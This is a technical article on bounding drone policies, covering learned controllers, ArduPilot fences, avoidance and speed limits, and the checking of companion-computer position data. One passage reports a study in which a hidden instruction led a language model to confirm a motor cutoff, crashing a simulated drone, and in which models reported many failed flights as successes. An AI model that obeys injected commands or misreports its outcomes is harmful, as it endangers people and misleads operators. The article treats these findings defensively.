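Policies that command rotation rates and total thrust have a strong record in drone racing. In 2022, a drone called Swift used these commands to become the first autonomous system to beat champion-level pilots, reaching about 22 m/s. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports races of up to four drones at once, also at 22 m/s, using policies with the same commands. Their fastest three-lap time trial took 16.07 s, against 17.11 s for Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the policy always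 finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. A motion-capture system in the room gave these drones their own and their rivals' positions, so the result is much stronger evidence about control than about flying with onboard cameras.

An inspection drone has less to gain from rotation-rate commands. In Kaufmann and colleagues' real flights, hovering with velocity commands gave an average error of 6 cm, against 4 cm with rotation rates. On a gentle path that peaks below 4 m/s, the errors were 60 cm and 8 cm. If the inspection drone works 3 m from the wall, widening the margin to allow for a 60 cm error is easier than giving up the lean and speed limits. A drone that has to fly through a window frame might not have room for a wider margin.

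### Neural networks on the flight controller

The delay that made motor commands fail in 2022 largely disappears if the network runs on the flight controller. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone built this way, which raced in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. A companion computer processed the camera images and estimated the drone's position. A network with three layers of 64 neurons ran on the flight controller 500 times a second and set the motors directly. It could take a motor from zero to full power in 2 ms. The drone reached 28.2 m/s and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

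*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that a rival entry with separate modules for perception, planning and control reached 43.2 km/h (12 m/s) in the main time trial. The two teams also used different vision software, so it is unknown how much of the speed gap is due to direct motor control. At the competition in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat an AI drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final, according to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026). TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship at 12.03 s, ahead of the MonoRace team's 12.83 s, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*.

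Racing teams also tolerate failures that an inspection company could not. The most reliable MonoRace network succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, and most of the mishaps were due to development or hardware problems. A faster network finished five of its seven flights and crashed in the other two because hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit and corrupted the state estimate.

A drone can fly this fast without a learned controller. *Cybflight* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 31.4 m/s outdoors, using conventional, model-based control that ran entirely on one microcontroller. The drone weighed 0.6 kg and could produce thrust of 8.2 times its weight. Its planner also commands thrust and rotation rates, so racing speeds may well require low-level commands, but engineers can write the code that issues them. Lin and colleagues plan to let learned policies use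 the same interfaces, which would put the policy and the code meant to restrain it on one chip.

PX4 users can already replace the autopilot's control loops with a neural network. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes an earlier small network that replaced the PID controller in Betaflight, a hobby autopilot. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using one network to replace the position, velocity, attitude and rotation-rate loops and the motor mixer. The network takes in 15 numbers, including the position error and the rotation rates, and outputs four motor commands. A full pass takes 138 microseconds, about 9% of the time available at 650 passes a second, and a network of fixed size does nearly the same amount of arithmetic on every pass, so timing is not a problem. The difficulty is that no readable line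 of code caps the lean angle any more, because the network sets the angle as part of computing the motor commands.

The remaining option is to leave the mode. Hegre and colleagues took off under PX4's ordinary controllers, switched to the network in the air and switched back to land. This works well for a research flight with an attentive pilot. But the drone in the rotation-rate example was upside down in 0.9 s, so a person might not react in time, and automatic switching needs a monitor that detects trouble early. PX4's *Neural Networks* describes the module as experimental and to be used at the builder's own risk.

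PX4 includes a second experimental module based on a network called RAPTOR. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (*RAPTOR*, 2025) trained 1,000 controllers, each for a different simulated quadcopter, and then trained a single network with 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. That network flew ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg without retraining. Users can upload new versions of the network to the flight controller's memory card over MAVLink, according to PX4's *Neural Network Control*. A companion computer that can upload these files could replace the low layer's controller as well as command it.

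RAPTOR is also an exception to the usual arrangement, in which readable code carries out high-level commands. It accepts position targets, the top rung of the ladder, but uses a learned network to turn them into motor commands. In *VLN on the Fly*, Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) built a drone that uses RAPTOR. A vision-language model (a network that takes in text and images) picks one of nine regions of the camera image, a conventional planner computes a path to it, and RAPTOR drives the motors. Hand-written code rejects any goal outside a fixed box around the take-off point. The drone reached its target in 13 of 15 flights, with motion capture supplying its position.

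That check limits the goals, but the network still controls the motion. In those flights, the drone strayed from its planned path by 33 cm on average, so a goal just inside the box could easily have taken it outside. A builder could shrink the box by a measured margin, but that margin would depend on test flights of a learned controller.

Developers are still working on systems that keep the two computers separate. In *Veloxity*, Ward, Bascom and colleagues (2026) rewrote the ROSflight flight-controller software in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory errors before the code runs, and kept high-level control and planning on a companion computer. Rust would also help if a neural network ran on the same chip as the flight controller, because one module could less easily corrupt another's data, but it would not limit which commands the network sends.

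### Language models with a short list of commands

Language models, by contrast, send high-level commands, partly because they are slow. The model in Tayar and colleagues' drone typically took 0.79 s to answer, long enough for the inspection drone to fly 8 m at top speed. Ramos Silva and Burke's *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) lets language models fly ArduPilot and PX4 aircraft only by calling functions such as "take off" or "fly to this point". A ground server checks each call against limits on height, speed and position before anything goes to the aircraft.

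The researchers ran 1,010 simulated flights, 110 of which called for leaving the permitted zone. The models declined 48 of these missions, the server blocked the other 62, and no aircraft left the zone. But the server checks the targets the models request, so a strong wind or a bad position estimate could still carry a drone out of the zone. The tests on real quadcopters took place inside netted cages.

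The models were poor at judging time and their own success. When told to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. They reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. These results support leaving deadlines to ordinary code and judging flights from the vehicle's records.

A short list of high-level functions can still contain a dangerous one. The server answered a first request to cut the motors with a warning and a one-time code, which the model had to send back before the motors would stop. When the researchers hid an instruction to cut the motors in a model's input, the model returned the code and the simulated aircraft lost power. Cutting the motors takes a single command and no piloting skill, and none of the control loops can reduce its effect. For the inspection drone, the builder should permit position or velocity targets by name,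 check their type masks, and refuse every other message from the policy, including any that can switch off the motors in the air.

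## Setting speed limits and fences from braking distance

If the policy sends only position or velocity targets, the inspection drone's stopping distance is predictable. A builder can use that distance to work out how fast the drone may fly near a boundary and how far inside the boundary a fence must be.

### The braking rule

A drone flying toward a boundary at speed v covers a distance v·τ before braking takes hold, where τ is the delay. It then slows at a steady rate a. That takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the drone covers another v²/(2a). It can stop within a free distance d only if

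v·τ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

With a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 2.5 m/s², the inspection drone needs 23 m to stop from 10 m/s, 3 m during the delay and 20 m while braking. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the drone needs only 6.5 m in total to stop from 5 m/s.

Builders usually know the distance and want the highest safe speed, which is

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

By this formula, a 2 m margin is enough only up to 2.5 m/s.

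The value of v should be the highest speed the drone may reach, because the policy could still be accelerating during the delay. Suppose the drone is moving at 2.5 m/s and leaning its full 30° toward the wall when something triggers braking. It gains another 1.7 m/s during the 0.3 s delay and needs 4.5 m to stop, more than twice the margin. A speed cap of 2.5 m/s prevents this if the flight controller enforces it.

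The room a drone needs to stop before a boundary depends only on its speed toward that boundary. A drone flying along the façade at 5 m/s, angled 10° toward it, approaches the wall at 0.9 m/s and needs about 0.4 m to stop. A fixed speed cap applies in every direction, so it has to be low enough for the drone to stop even if the policy turns it straight at the wall. A limit that the flight controller recalculates from the distance to the wall could allow fast flight along the wall but only slow flight toward it.

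### Wind, limited jerk and position error

In level flight, a = g · tan θ, so a 30° lean cap allows 5.7 m/s² of braking. Planning on all of it would reduce the stopping distance at 10 m/s to 12 m, but a drone needs part of that lean to resist wind. A user's question on the PX4 forum, *[Question] Collision Prevention Behavior under Strong Headwind*, gives 10 to 15° as an example of the lean needed just to hold position.

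If a wind of that strength blows the inspection drone toward the façade, a 15° lean away from the wall produces 2.6 m/s², which only cancels the wind. The 30° cap leaves 3.0 m/s² for slowing down, a little more than the planned 2.5 m/s². A 20° cap would leave only 0.9 m/s², and stopping from 10 m/s would take 56 m. These figures are pessimistic because wind pushes less on a drone that is already moving with it. Even so, the planned braking should stay well below what the lean cap allows.

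A gust can also push the drone past its speed cap. At 12 m/s the drone needs 32 m to stop, and 20% more speed adds about 40% to that distance.

The rule also assumes that braking begins at full strength. In practice, ArduPilot limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so that the vehicle doesn't lurch. If braking builds up and fades away at a jerk of j, the drone travels an extra

v·a/(2j)

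With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes half a second to reach 2.5 m/s², which adds 2.5 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s. A builder who measured the 0.3 s delay in flight, with the jerk limit active, may already have counted some of this distance.

Position error adds directly to the distance. The last column of this table includes the jerk limit and a 3 m error:

| Speed | Distance during delay | Distance while braking | Total | Total with jerk limit and 3 m error |
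|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.25 m | 2.0 m | 5.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 5.0 m | 6.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 7.5 m/s | 2.25 m | 11.25 m | 13.5 m | 18.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 3.0 m | 20.0 m | 23.0 m | 28.5 m |

When a drone works 3 m from a wall, a 3 m position error can leave it no room to brake at any speed. A fence that relies on GPS therefore cannot protect the wall, however accurately the builder draws it. The fence can still keep the drone on the site, but the drone needs a rangefinder to avoid hitting the wall.

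Values for these limits copied from an older guide may be in the wrong units, because ArduPilot 4.7 renamed many parameters and converted them from centimetres to metres and from hundredths of a degree to degrees. The horizontal speed limit, for example, changed from WPNAV_SPEED to WP_SPD, and an old value of 500 cm/s is now entered as 5 m/s. The upgrade converts stored values automatically, but a builder's own setup scripts may still use the old names and numbers.

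### Fence types and height references

ArduPilot's *Fences* describes fences defined by a maximum height, a minimum height, a cylinder centred on the home position, or shapes the builder draws on a map. These shapes can be circles or polygons, with up to 70 points according to ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*. An inclusion fence keeps the vehicle inside a shape, and an exclusion fence keeps it out.

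On copters, ArduPilot selects every fence type by default except the minimum-height fence. Selecting that fence and setting FENCE_ENABLE to 1 does not turn it on; that takes a separate command from a ground station or a switch on the pilot's radio. ArduPilot turns it off automatically for landing.

By default, the drone has to stay inside all of its inclusion fences at once. If one polygon covers the strip in front of the north façade and another covers the strip in front of the west façade, the drone can fly only at the corner where they overlap. An option in FENCE_OPTIONS combines the polygons into one area.

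The drawn shapes have no top or bottom, so an exclusion zone around a cable 12 m up also blocks all the air above and below the cable. The two height limits apply across the whole site, so the builder cannot set a lower ceiling over one part of it.

Builders can measure each height limit from sea level, from home, from the state estimator's origin or from the terrain below. Home is the default, but it causes problems on sloping ground. If the drone takes off from a car park 8 m below the foot of the building, a minimum height of 5 m above home is 3 m underground at the façade.

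From version 4.7, copters can avoid this problem by measuring height from the terrain, but this requires a terrain database. ArduPilot does not let the motors start until it has the data. If the height above terrain becomes unavailable in flight, ArduPilot treats the fence as breached as a precaution, so the vehicle reacts instead of flying on without a limit. But terrain data describes only the ground, so it would not keep the drone off a balcony.

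A bound also requires the vehicle to start inside its permitted set. ArduPilot 4.6 added a check before arming (enabling the motors) that the vehicle is inside its polygon fence, according to its release notes (ArduPilot, 2025).

### When the drone has already crossed the line

When the vehicle crosses a fence, ArduPilot carries out the action set in FENCE_ACTION, such as returning to the launch point, landing or braking. While a copter is outside the fence, it rejects mode changes, so the companion cannot switch it back to Guided.

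If the inspection drone starts to brake as it crosses the fence at 10 m/s, it stops 23 m beyond it. ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence* recommends a radius of at least 30 m. With a 30 m radius, the drone would stop 53 m from home. After a breach, ArduPilot sets up a backup fence 20 m further out, but the drone would cross that one too before it could stop.

The fence should sit inside the true boundary by at least the full stopping distance. On a site 60 m wide, this leaves a strip 14 m wide for a drone that flies at 10 m/s, or 47 m for one limited to 5 m/s. Allowing for the jerk limit and a 3 m position error reduces these widths to 3 m and 38.5 m, so on a small site a lower speed limit gives the drone far more room. An archived ArduPilot page for older aeroplane firmware recommends about 30 m of extra margin for one model aeroplane, because the plane has momentum when it reaches the fence and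 needs time to turn.

The same calculation applies to height. If the drone climbs at 2.5 m/s and can slow its climb at 1 m/s², it rises another 3.9 m after crossing the altitude fence. A builder who has to keep the drone below a true height of 50 m might set the fence at 38 m, which also allows 8 m for the barometer's drift with the weather.

ArduPilot's margin settings do not replace this extra distance. FENCE_MARGIN is the distance the vehicle should keep from a fence, and version 4.7 added a separate horizontal setting, FENCE_MARGIN_XY. The avoidance and path-planning code uses the margin, and ArduPilot can warn the ground station when the vehicle enters it. The breach action starts only when the vehicle crosses the fence. In a mode without avoidance, a 23 m margin might produce a warning, but the vehicle would go just as far past the fence.

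Fences also depend on a reliable position estimate. If a copter loses GPS lock and the failsafe for an unreliable state estimate triggers, ArduPilot disables the fence. A copter flying autonomously then lands.

### Shortening the velocity before the line

ArduPilot's other approach is to reduce the commanded velocity as the vehicle nears a boundary, to keep it from crossing. Its developers built this for Loiter, a mode in which the pilot's sticks set a velocity and the vehicle holds its position when the sticks are centred. With avoidance set up, a copter in Loiter normally stops before it breaches a fence. The same code can also use distances from proximity sensors, such as laser scanners and other rangefinders.

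ArduPilot's *Copter Object Avoidance* describes code that divides the space around the vehicle into eight 45° sectors, the first centred straight ahead. Some sensor drivers use a different number. The code keeps only the nearest reading in each sector and uses these readings to build a barrier around the vehicle. Each corner of the barrier lies on the line between two sectors, at a cautiously short distance from the vehicle. The code then reduces the desired velocity so that the vehicle can stop before the barrier.

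The braking rule gives approximate speed limits, though ArduPilot's exact formula may differ. Suppose the policy commands 10 m/s straight at the façade and the margin is 2 m. At 12 m from the façade, the drone has 10 m of free distance, so the highest safe speed is 6.4 m/s. The limit falls to 4.3 m/s at 7 m, 2.5 m/s at 4 m, and zero at 2 m. In an ArduPilot test with a 360° laser scanner, a copter stopped 2 m from a fence regardless of its approach speed.

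That result depends on the sensor detecting the barrier early enough. If the sensor's range is 15 m and the margin is 2 m, the inspection drone can stop in time only from 7.3 m/s or less. If the speed limit is left at 10 m/s, the drone may fly into the margin or the wall even if the avoidance code works correctly.

AVOID_ACCEL_MAX limits how hard the vehicle accelerates to avoid something, and setting it too low makes the same problem worse. At 1 m/s², the highest safe speed with this sensor drops to 4.8 m/s. ArduPilot's *Simple Object Avoidance* recommends reducing the parameter if avoidance feels jerky, but warns that the vehicle may then be unable to stop in time.

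The drone also uses up distance between readings. ArduPilot should receive distance messages 10 to 50 times a second. At 10 Hz, a reading can be 0.1 s old before the next one arrives, and at top speed the drone flies 1 m in that time.

Eight sectors are coarse for inspection work. Each is 7.7 m wide at a range of 10 m, so two pieces of scaffolding with a 3 m gap between them can look like a solid barrier. The wide sectors can also slow a drone flying along a flat wall. If the wall is 3 m to the right, its nearest point is 7.8 m away in the forward sector and 3.2 m away in the forward-right sector. If the code places the corner between these sectors at the shorter distance, the barrier crosses the drone's path 4.2 m ahead, although the air in front is clear. With a 2 m margin, the braking rule would then limit the drone to about 2.7 m/s along the entire wall. A sensor driver with narrower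 sectors would reduce the effect.

If a sensor covers only some directions, ArduPilot fills each empty sector with the distance from a neighbouring one where it can. This creates a cup-shaped barrier around the obstacle, but the filled-in distances are guesses. The vehicle may also back away from anything that comes within the margin. A drone with only a forward sensor cannot detect obstacles behind it, so the builder might prefer to disable backing away by setting AVOID_BACKUP_SPD to zero.

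The AVOID_ALT_MIN setting turns avoidance off below a chosen height, because wide sensors may mistake the ground for an obstacle during take-off and landing. If a builder sets it to 3 m, a policy could command a descent to 2 m and then fly the drone into a wall. A minimum-height fence at 3 m would not fully prevent this, because the breach action starts only after the drone crosses the fence.

### Planning a route around a boundary

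ArduPilot can also plan a path around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. Its Bendy Ruler planner probes in many directions around the vehicle and picks one that is open enough and still leads toward the destination. The planner ignores anything beyond its lookahead distance. ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance with Bendy Ruler* gives typical values of 5 m for the lookahead distance and 2 m for the distance to keep from obstacles.

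These values suit a slow vehicle. To stop within 5 m, the inspection drone can't fly faster than 4.3 m/s, and to stop 2 m short of the obstacle it can't exceed 3.2 m/s. Swerving does not solve the problem, because moving 2 m sideways at 2.5 m/s² takes about 1.3 s, during which a drone at 10 m/s flies 13 m forward. A builder who keeps ArduPilot's default speed of 10 m/s needs a much longer lookahead distance and a sensor with enough range to support it.

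A second version of Bendy Ruler checks only four directions: straight ahead, up, down and back. ArduPilot recommends setting a height fence with it, because the vehicle may climb over an obstacle. The inspection drone would be likely to do this at a façade with open sky above it.

The other planner uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network of points. Both planners still receive corrections. Version 4.7 fixed a height bug in Bendy Ruler and a fault in how the Dijkstra planner detects corners.

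### Which protections work in Guided mode

The flight controller detects a fence breach in every flight mode, so it can take the breach action whichever type of command the policy sends, as long as the vehicle has a valid position estimate. The other protections depend on the type of command.

ArduPilot also refuses a position command if the target lies outside the fence, but this check does not cover the route to the target. If the fence is an L-shaped strip around the corner of a building, a target at the other façade is inside the fence, but the straight line to it runs through the building. Path planning can route around the building if it is marked as an exclusion zone.

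In Guided mode, path planning also needs the GUID_OPTIONS value of 64. In the forum thread *Drone not avoiding obstacles*, a user's drone avoided obstacles with Bendy Ruler in Auto mode but flew into them in Guided. A developer pointed out the missing option, which the wiki had not mentioned, and the user then reported that everything worked.

It is less clear whether ArduPilot shortens velocity commands in Guided mode. *Copter Object Avoidance*, the developer page, says the avoidance feature introduced in version 3.5 also works for Guided velocity commands, but *Simple Object Avoidance*, the user page, says horizontal avoidance works only in Loiter and AltHold.

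Developers in *Drone not avoiding obstacles* supported the narrower account. One wrote that the better version of simple avoidance was "only meant for Loiter at the moment". Another expected version 4.6.0 to extend it to Auto and Guided, but only for obstacles that proximity sensors detect. That change would not stop a vehicle at a fence. Manish, another forum user, reported that the copter still did not stop when he tried the proposed code in a simulator, though a setup error could have caused this.

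The release notes for version 4.7.0 do not list the extension among the changes to copters, but they include the removal of AltHold's lean-based avoidance, which ArduPilot says "never worked well". The user page is therefore out of date on at least one point, and the developer page is even older.

Someone building a drone can check whether a particular firmware version shortens Guided-mode velocity commands near a fence. The first step is to search that version's Guided-mode code for calls to `adjust_velocity`, which the developer page names as the function that shortens velocities. The second is to command 5 m/s toward a fence in a simulator. If the drone stops before the line, the code shortened the command. If it crosses the line and then reacts, only the breach action is working. The test needs repeating with a simulated wall, since fences and proximity sensors have separate settings.

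Until then, the safe assumption is that nothing reduces a commanded velocity as the vehicle approaches a boundary. *Using ArduPilot Obstacle Avoidance While Controlling Copter via ROS2 /ap/cmd_vel*, a post by a student, describes an apparent case of this. The student had wired a laser scanner directly to the flight controller, but the companion computer sent velocity commands, and the documentation described simple avoidance as unavailable in Guided mode and path planning as unavailable for velocity commands. On that reading, the vehicle could fly into a wall even while the flight controller was measuring the distance to it.

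| Guided command | Action after crossing a fence | Stopping before a boundary | Planning a route around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes | Refuses targets outside the fence; stopping for obstacles needs a test | Yes, with 64 added to GUID_OPTIONS |
| Velocity | Yes | Sources conflict; needs a test | No |
| Acceleration | Yes | Not documented; needs a test | No |
| Attitude or rotation rate | Yes, with a position estimate | No velocity target to shorten | No |

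The breach action gives a usable bound only if the drone's speed has a known maximum. With attitude commands and raw thrust, the faulty command in the earlier example took the drone to 18 m/s in one second. Even if the flight controller could recover at once and brake as planned, the drone would need 70 m to stop.

Velocity commands raise a milder version of the same problem. While developing version 4.1, ArduPilot's developers applied the ordinary speed limits to velocity commands, but planned to remove those limits after a user objected. If a test shows that WP_SPD does not clip velocity commands in the installed version, the fence has to allow for the drone's actual top speed. According to ArduPilot, a typical copter can reach 10 to 13 m/s before it becomes unable to hold both its speed and its height. At 13 m/s, the inspection drone needs 38 m to stop, excluding any margin for wind, jerk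 or position error.

Position commands are the better choice for this drone if its policy can work with them. The builder could set WP_SPD to 2.5 m/s, add 64 to GUID_OPTIONS, mark the building as an exclusion zone and place the outer fence at least 5.6 m inside the true boundary. The slower target updates matter little for flying from one window to the next, but would matter a great deal for following a moving object.

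## Checking position and obstacle data that comes from the companion

The fence margins calculated earlier allow for a position error of 3 m, which suits GPS with a fair view of the sky. GPS may be less accurate beside tall walls, so the inspection drone's builder may use external navigation instead, which makes the fence rely on position data from the companion. If the companion reports a position 10 m inside the fence when the drone has already crossed it, the flight controller won't act, even though its code is working as intended.

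### What the companion can supply

The builder picks a source for each part of the state estimate: horizontal position, height, horizontal and vertical velocity, and heading. ArduPilot's *EKF Source Selection and Switching* lists external navigation as an option beside GPS, the barometer and the compass. According to *Non-GPS Position Estimation*, also from ArduPilot, the companion must send its measurements at 4 Hz or faster, preferably in an ODOMETRY message, which carries position, velocity and attitude. With external navigation, ArduPilot's autonomous modes work as they do with GPS (ArduPilot's *Non-GPS Navigation* covers the alternatives).

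*How can EKF state be updated using external computation (e.g., SLAM)?*, a forum post by the developers of an underwater drone, describes a setup in which the position data is almost entirely dependent on the program that commands the vehicle. That program switches all five sources to external navigation, sets the origin from which ArduPilot measures position, and streams positions from SLAM, which maps the surroundings while locating the vehicle in them. It then selects Guided mode, arms the vehicle and sends it movement commands. A fault in the program could cause it to send the vehicle to the wrong place and report that it was in the right one.

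Most builders don't need to hand over that much. The barometer is ArduPilot's default source for height and the compass is its default for heading, and both can stay in use while the camera supplies only horizontal position and velocity. The altitude fence then still relies on a sensor that the companion's vision software cannot affect. (The companion can also switch between stored sets of sources with a MAVLink command, so this protection depends on permissions too.)

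Without GPS, the crew has to set the origin by hand or with a script, or let ArduPilot 4.7 restore it from the previous flight. Camera-based positions usually start from zero at the point where the software starts. If the crew restarts the drone 15 m from the stored origin, every position and the fence are off by 15 m before take-off. Nothing in flight reveals the mistake, because the drone's movements are consistent with one another.

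Obstacle distances can also come from the companion. In an ArduPilot example, a stereo camera on an NVIDIA companion board sends forward distances over MAVLink, and the flight controller uses those messages to build the barrier where it stops the vehicle. Each message has fields for the time and expected error of the reading, but ArduPilot ignores both.

The policy may use the same camera that supplies the distance messages. If low sun on a glass façade hides the wall, the policy commands full speed and the messages show clear air. A builder could write a check that catches frozen readings, since at 2 m/s toward a wall, readings that arrive ten times a second should shrink by 20 cm each time. This check would not catch a missed wall, because the code would have no shrinking distance to check.

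### How the filter tests a measurement

Position data at least has to pass a test. The filter compares each position that arrives with its own prediction. The gap between the measured position z and the predicted position p is called the innovation. The filter divides its square by the variance it expects the gap to have and accepts the measurement if

(z − p)² / (P + R) ≤ g²

P is the variance of the prediction, R is the variance of the measurement, and g is the gate, the largest gap between the two that the filter accepts, in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m for the predicted position and 0.4 m for the camera's, the expected variance of the gap is P + R = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 m², which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With a gate of 3, the filter accepts a camera position up to 1.5 m from the prediction.

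The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that this ratio follows a known distribution if the filter's model is correct. A designer can therefore choose how often to reject good data. In one dimension, a gate of 3 rejects about one good measurement in 370.

ArduPilot has separate gates for position and velocity, set in hundredths of a standard deviation, so a value of 300 means 3 standard deviations. If the GPS position suddenly jumps by 4 m, the filter in the example rejects it. But if the disagreement lasts about 7 seconds, the filter usually resets its position and velocity to the GPS values it has been rejecting. If those values are wrong, the fence still moves 4 m.

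A larger EK3_GLITCH_RAD lets the filter ignore larger jumps, but errors from the inertial sensors and compass can then grow further before a reset. Setting it to zero makes the filter clip oversized gaps instead of rejecting the measurement, so bad data still gradually shifts the estimate. ArduPilot describes this behavior for GPS, so anyone using external navigation should test how the installed firmware handles a lasting jump in a simulator.

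The test depends on accurate variances. The ODOMETRY message has fields for the uncertainty of the companion's position and velocity, but ArduPilot doesn't use them. It does read a quality score, which runs from 1 (worst) to 100 (best), with −1 for failure. ArduPilot's *ModalAI VOXL*, a page about one camera-equipped companion board, suggests rejecting estimates that score below 10 or some higher threshold. This helps when the vision software detects the error, but software that has matched the wrong windows on a repetitive façade may send a wrong position with a high score. Version 4.7 corrected the variances that ArduPilot applies to external navigation, so a builder should repeat any gate tests done on older firmware.

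### Why slow drift passes

Suppose the camera's position estimate drifts by 0.2 m/s and the companion sends ten messages a second. Each message adds 2 cm to the error, well within the 1.5 m that the gate in the example allows. The filter also adjusts its velocity estimate to fit the new positions, so its next prediction already includes the drift, and the difference between the predicted and reported positions settles close to zero. After a minute the position is off by 12 m, and the drone reacts to the fence 12 m from where it should.

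Position drift becomes dangerous sooner near the façade. If the drone is trying to hover while its reported position drifts away from the façade at 0.2 m/s, the flight controller flies it toward the façade at the same speed to cancel the apparent movement. From 3 m away, the drone reaches the façade in 15 seconds unless the policy detects the drift and corrects for it.

The accelerometers can't reveal this, because they respond to changes in velocity. They read the same in a hover as in steady flight at 0.2 m/s. The flight controller could instead start from a known position and velocity and add up the accelerometer readings itself, but any constant error b in those readings grows into a position error of

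½bt²

Without position corrections, a constant acceleration bias of 0.05 m/s² causes a position error of 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 90 m after 60 seconds. An attitude error of only 0.3° is enough to produce this bias, because part of gravity then appears as sideways acceleration.

After t seconds, the camera's drift is 0.2t metres and the inertial error is 0.025t² metres. For the first 8 seconds the camera's error is larger, but never by more than 40 cm, which is within the camera's ordinary noise. After that, the inertial error is larger. The flight controller therefore can never use its accelerometers to show that the camera is drifting. The 7-second reset also makes sense because the filter's own prediction soon becomes worthless without an outside measurement.

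Tests over longer periods catch some faults that a single comparison misses. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) reports that a test on each sample caught short spikes but did poorly with intermittent dropouts, while a test on the sequence of innovations caught a persistent anomaly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends a moving average for each sensor to expose gradual degradation. Such an average would reveal a camera whose readings get noisier, but it might miss steady drift because the filter's velocity estimate follows the drift, leaving almost no gap between predicted and measured positions.

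Small innovations don't prove that an estimate is right, even when the measurement is good. In the bug report *EKF3 velocity divergence pre-arm*, the ArduPilot developer tridge describes a quadplane (an aeroplane with extra rotors for vertical take-off) that rolled over as it took off. GPS velocity looked fine, but the filter's velocity estimate was already badly wrong on the ground. The innovations stayed low, so there were no failsafes, warnings or failed arming checks. Replaying the log reproduced the fault in versions as old as 4.2.3, while an older filter, EKF2, handled the same data correctly. A companion didn't cause this fault, but ArduPilot's failsafe for an unreliable estimate relies on the same innovations, so it can fail to trigger during a large error.

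Panda (2026) found in simulation that position errors which passed the estimator's consistency test cut a learned policy's mission success from about 98% to 28–29% (*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*).

Detecting a bad source is also not enough if the drone has no other source. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) studies a drone that discards its GPS signal after detecting an attack and must escape using its remaining sensors, whose drift limits the time available. With an accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² and 5 m of spare room, the inspection drone would have about 14 seconds.

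### Ingenuity's two navigation failures

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew 72 times on Mars between 2021 and 2024, depended on a camera in much the same way. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025) describes its separate navigation and flight computers. The downward-facing camera took 30 pictures a second, a laser altimeter measured height 50 times a second, and a Kalman filter combined both with the inertial readings.

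Ingenuity's vision system used a hand-written algorithm, not a learned one, to pick out recognisable points on the ground and follow them from image to image. Its failures show what happens to a sound flight controller when it receives bad vision data, but they can't be used to estimate how often neural networks go wrong.

On flight 6, in May 2021, NASA's Ingenuity Mars helicopter was flying at 4 m/s when one camera image went missing, about 54 seconds after take-off. Losing one image would hardly have mattered by itself, but every later image then arrived with the wrong timestamp. The navigation software compared each image with what the camera should have seen at a different moment, so it kept correcting errors that didn't exist. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's chief pilot, writes in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* that the helicopter swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, at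 times tilting by more than 20°.

If the timestamps were off by one frame, the timing error was 33 ms, during which the helicopter flew 13 cm. The 1.5 m gate in the earlier example would not reject a 13 cm error. A drone's companion computer can introduce a similar timing error if its images wait in a queue before processing. At 10 m/s, an unexpected delay of 0.1 s puts the reported position 1 m behind the drone.

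Ingenuity still landed within about 5 m of its target. Grip credits two design decisions. The engineers had given the control system a wide stability margin, so it tolerated large errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore its camera during the last part of the descent, and once it did, it stopped swinging and touched down level. According to Roumage and colleagues, the helicopter stopped using the camera at a height of 1 m because of dust from the rotors. This precaution also protected it from the software fault.

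By January 2024 the helicopter had reached an area of sand ripples with few rocks for the camera to track. SpaceNews reports that the navigation system began having trouble on flight 70, though no more than on some earlier flights. On flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter hit the ground moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times what its designers had allowed for, but seemed undamaged.

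On flight 72, Ingenuity made a short hop to find out where it was. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that at about 20 seconds the software could no longer find enough points on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, Ingenuity was on the ground and out of contact, and all four rotor blades had snapped. In the investigators' most likely scenario, a wrong velocity estimate led to a fast sideways landing on a slope, and the sudden tilt overloaded the blades. The investigators had limited data, and Grip said that unseen damage from flight 71 might have contributed.

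Ignoring the camera near the ground had saved flight 6, but it couldn't correct a velocity estimate that was already wrong. Rejecting the camera data earlier might not have worked either, because 12 seconds passed between the loss of features and the end of the flight. In that time, with the 0.05 m/s² bias used above, inertial sensing alone would accumulate a velocity error of 0.6 m/s, slightly more than the 0.5 m/s sideways speed that the landing gear could take.

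*Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) reports that in earlier tests on Earth, over suitable ground, the same vision system's position estimate was never more than 1 m off after 200 seconds. That is an average drift of at most 5 mm per second, a fortieth of the drift in the façade example. A builder who measures drift in front of a brick wall can get an equally good figure, but it won't hold for a wall of plain glass.

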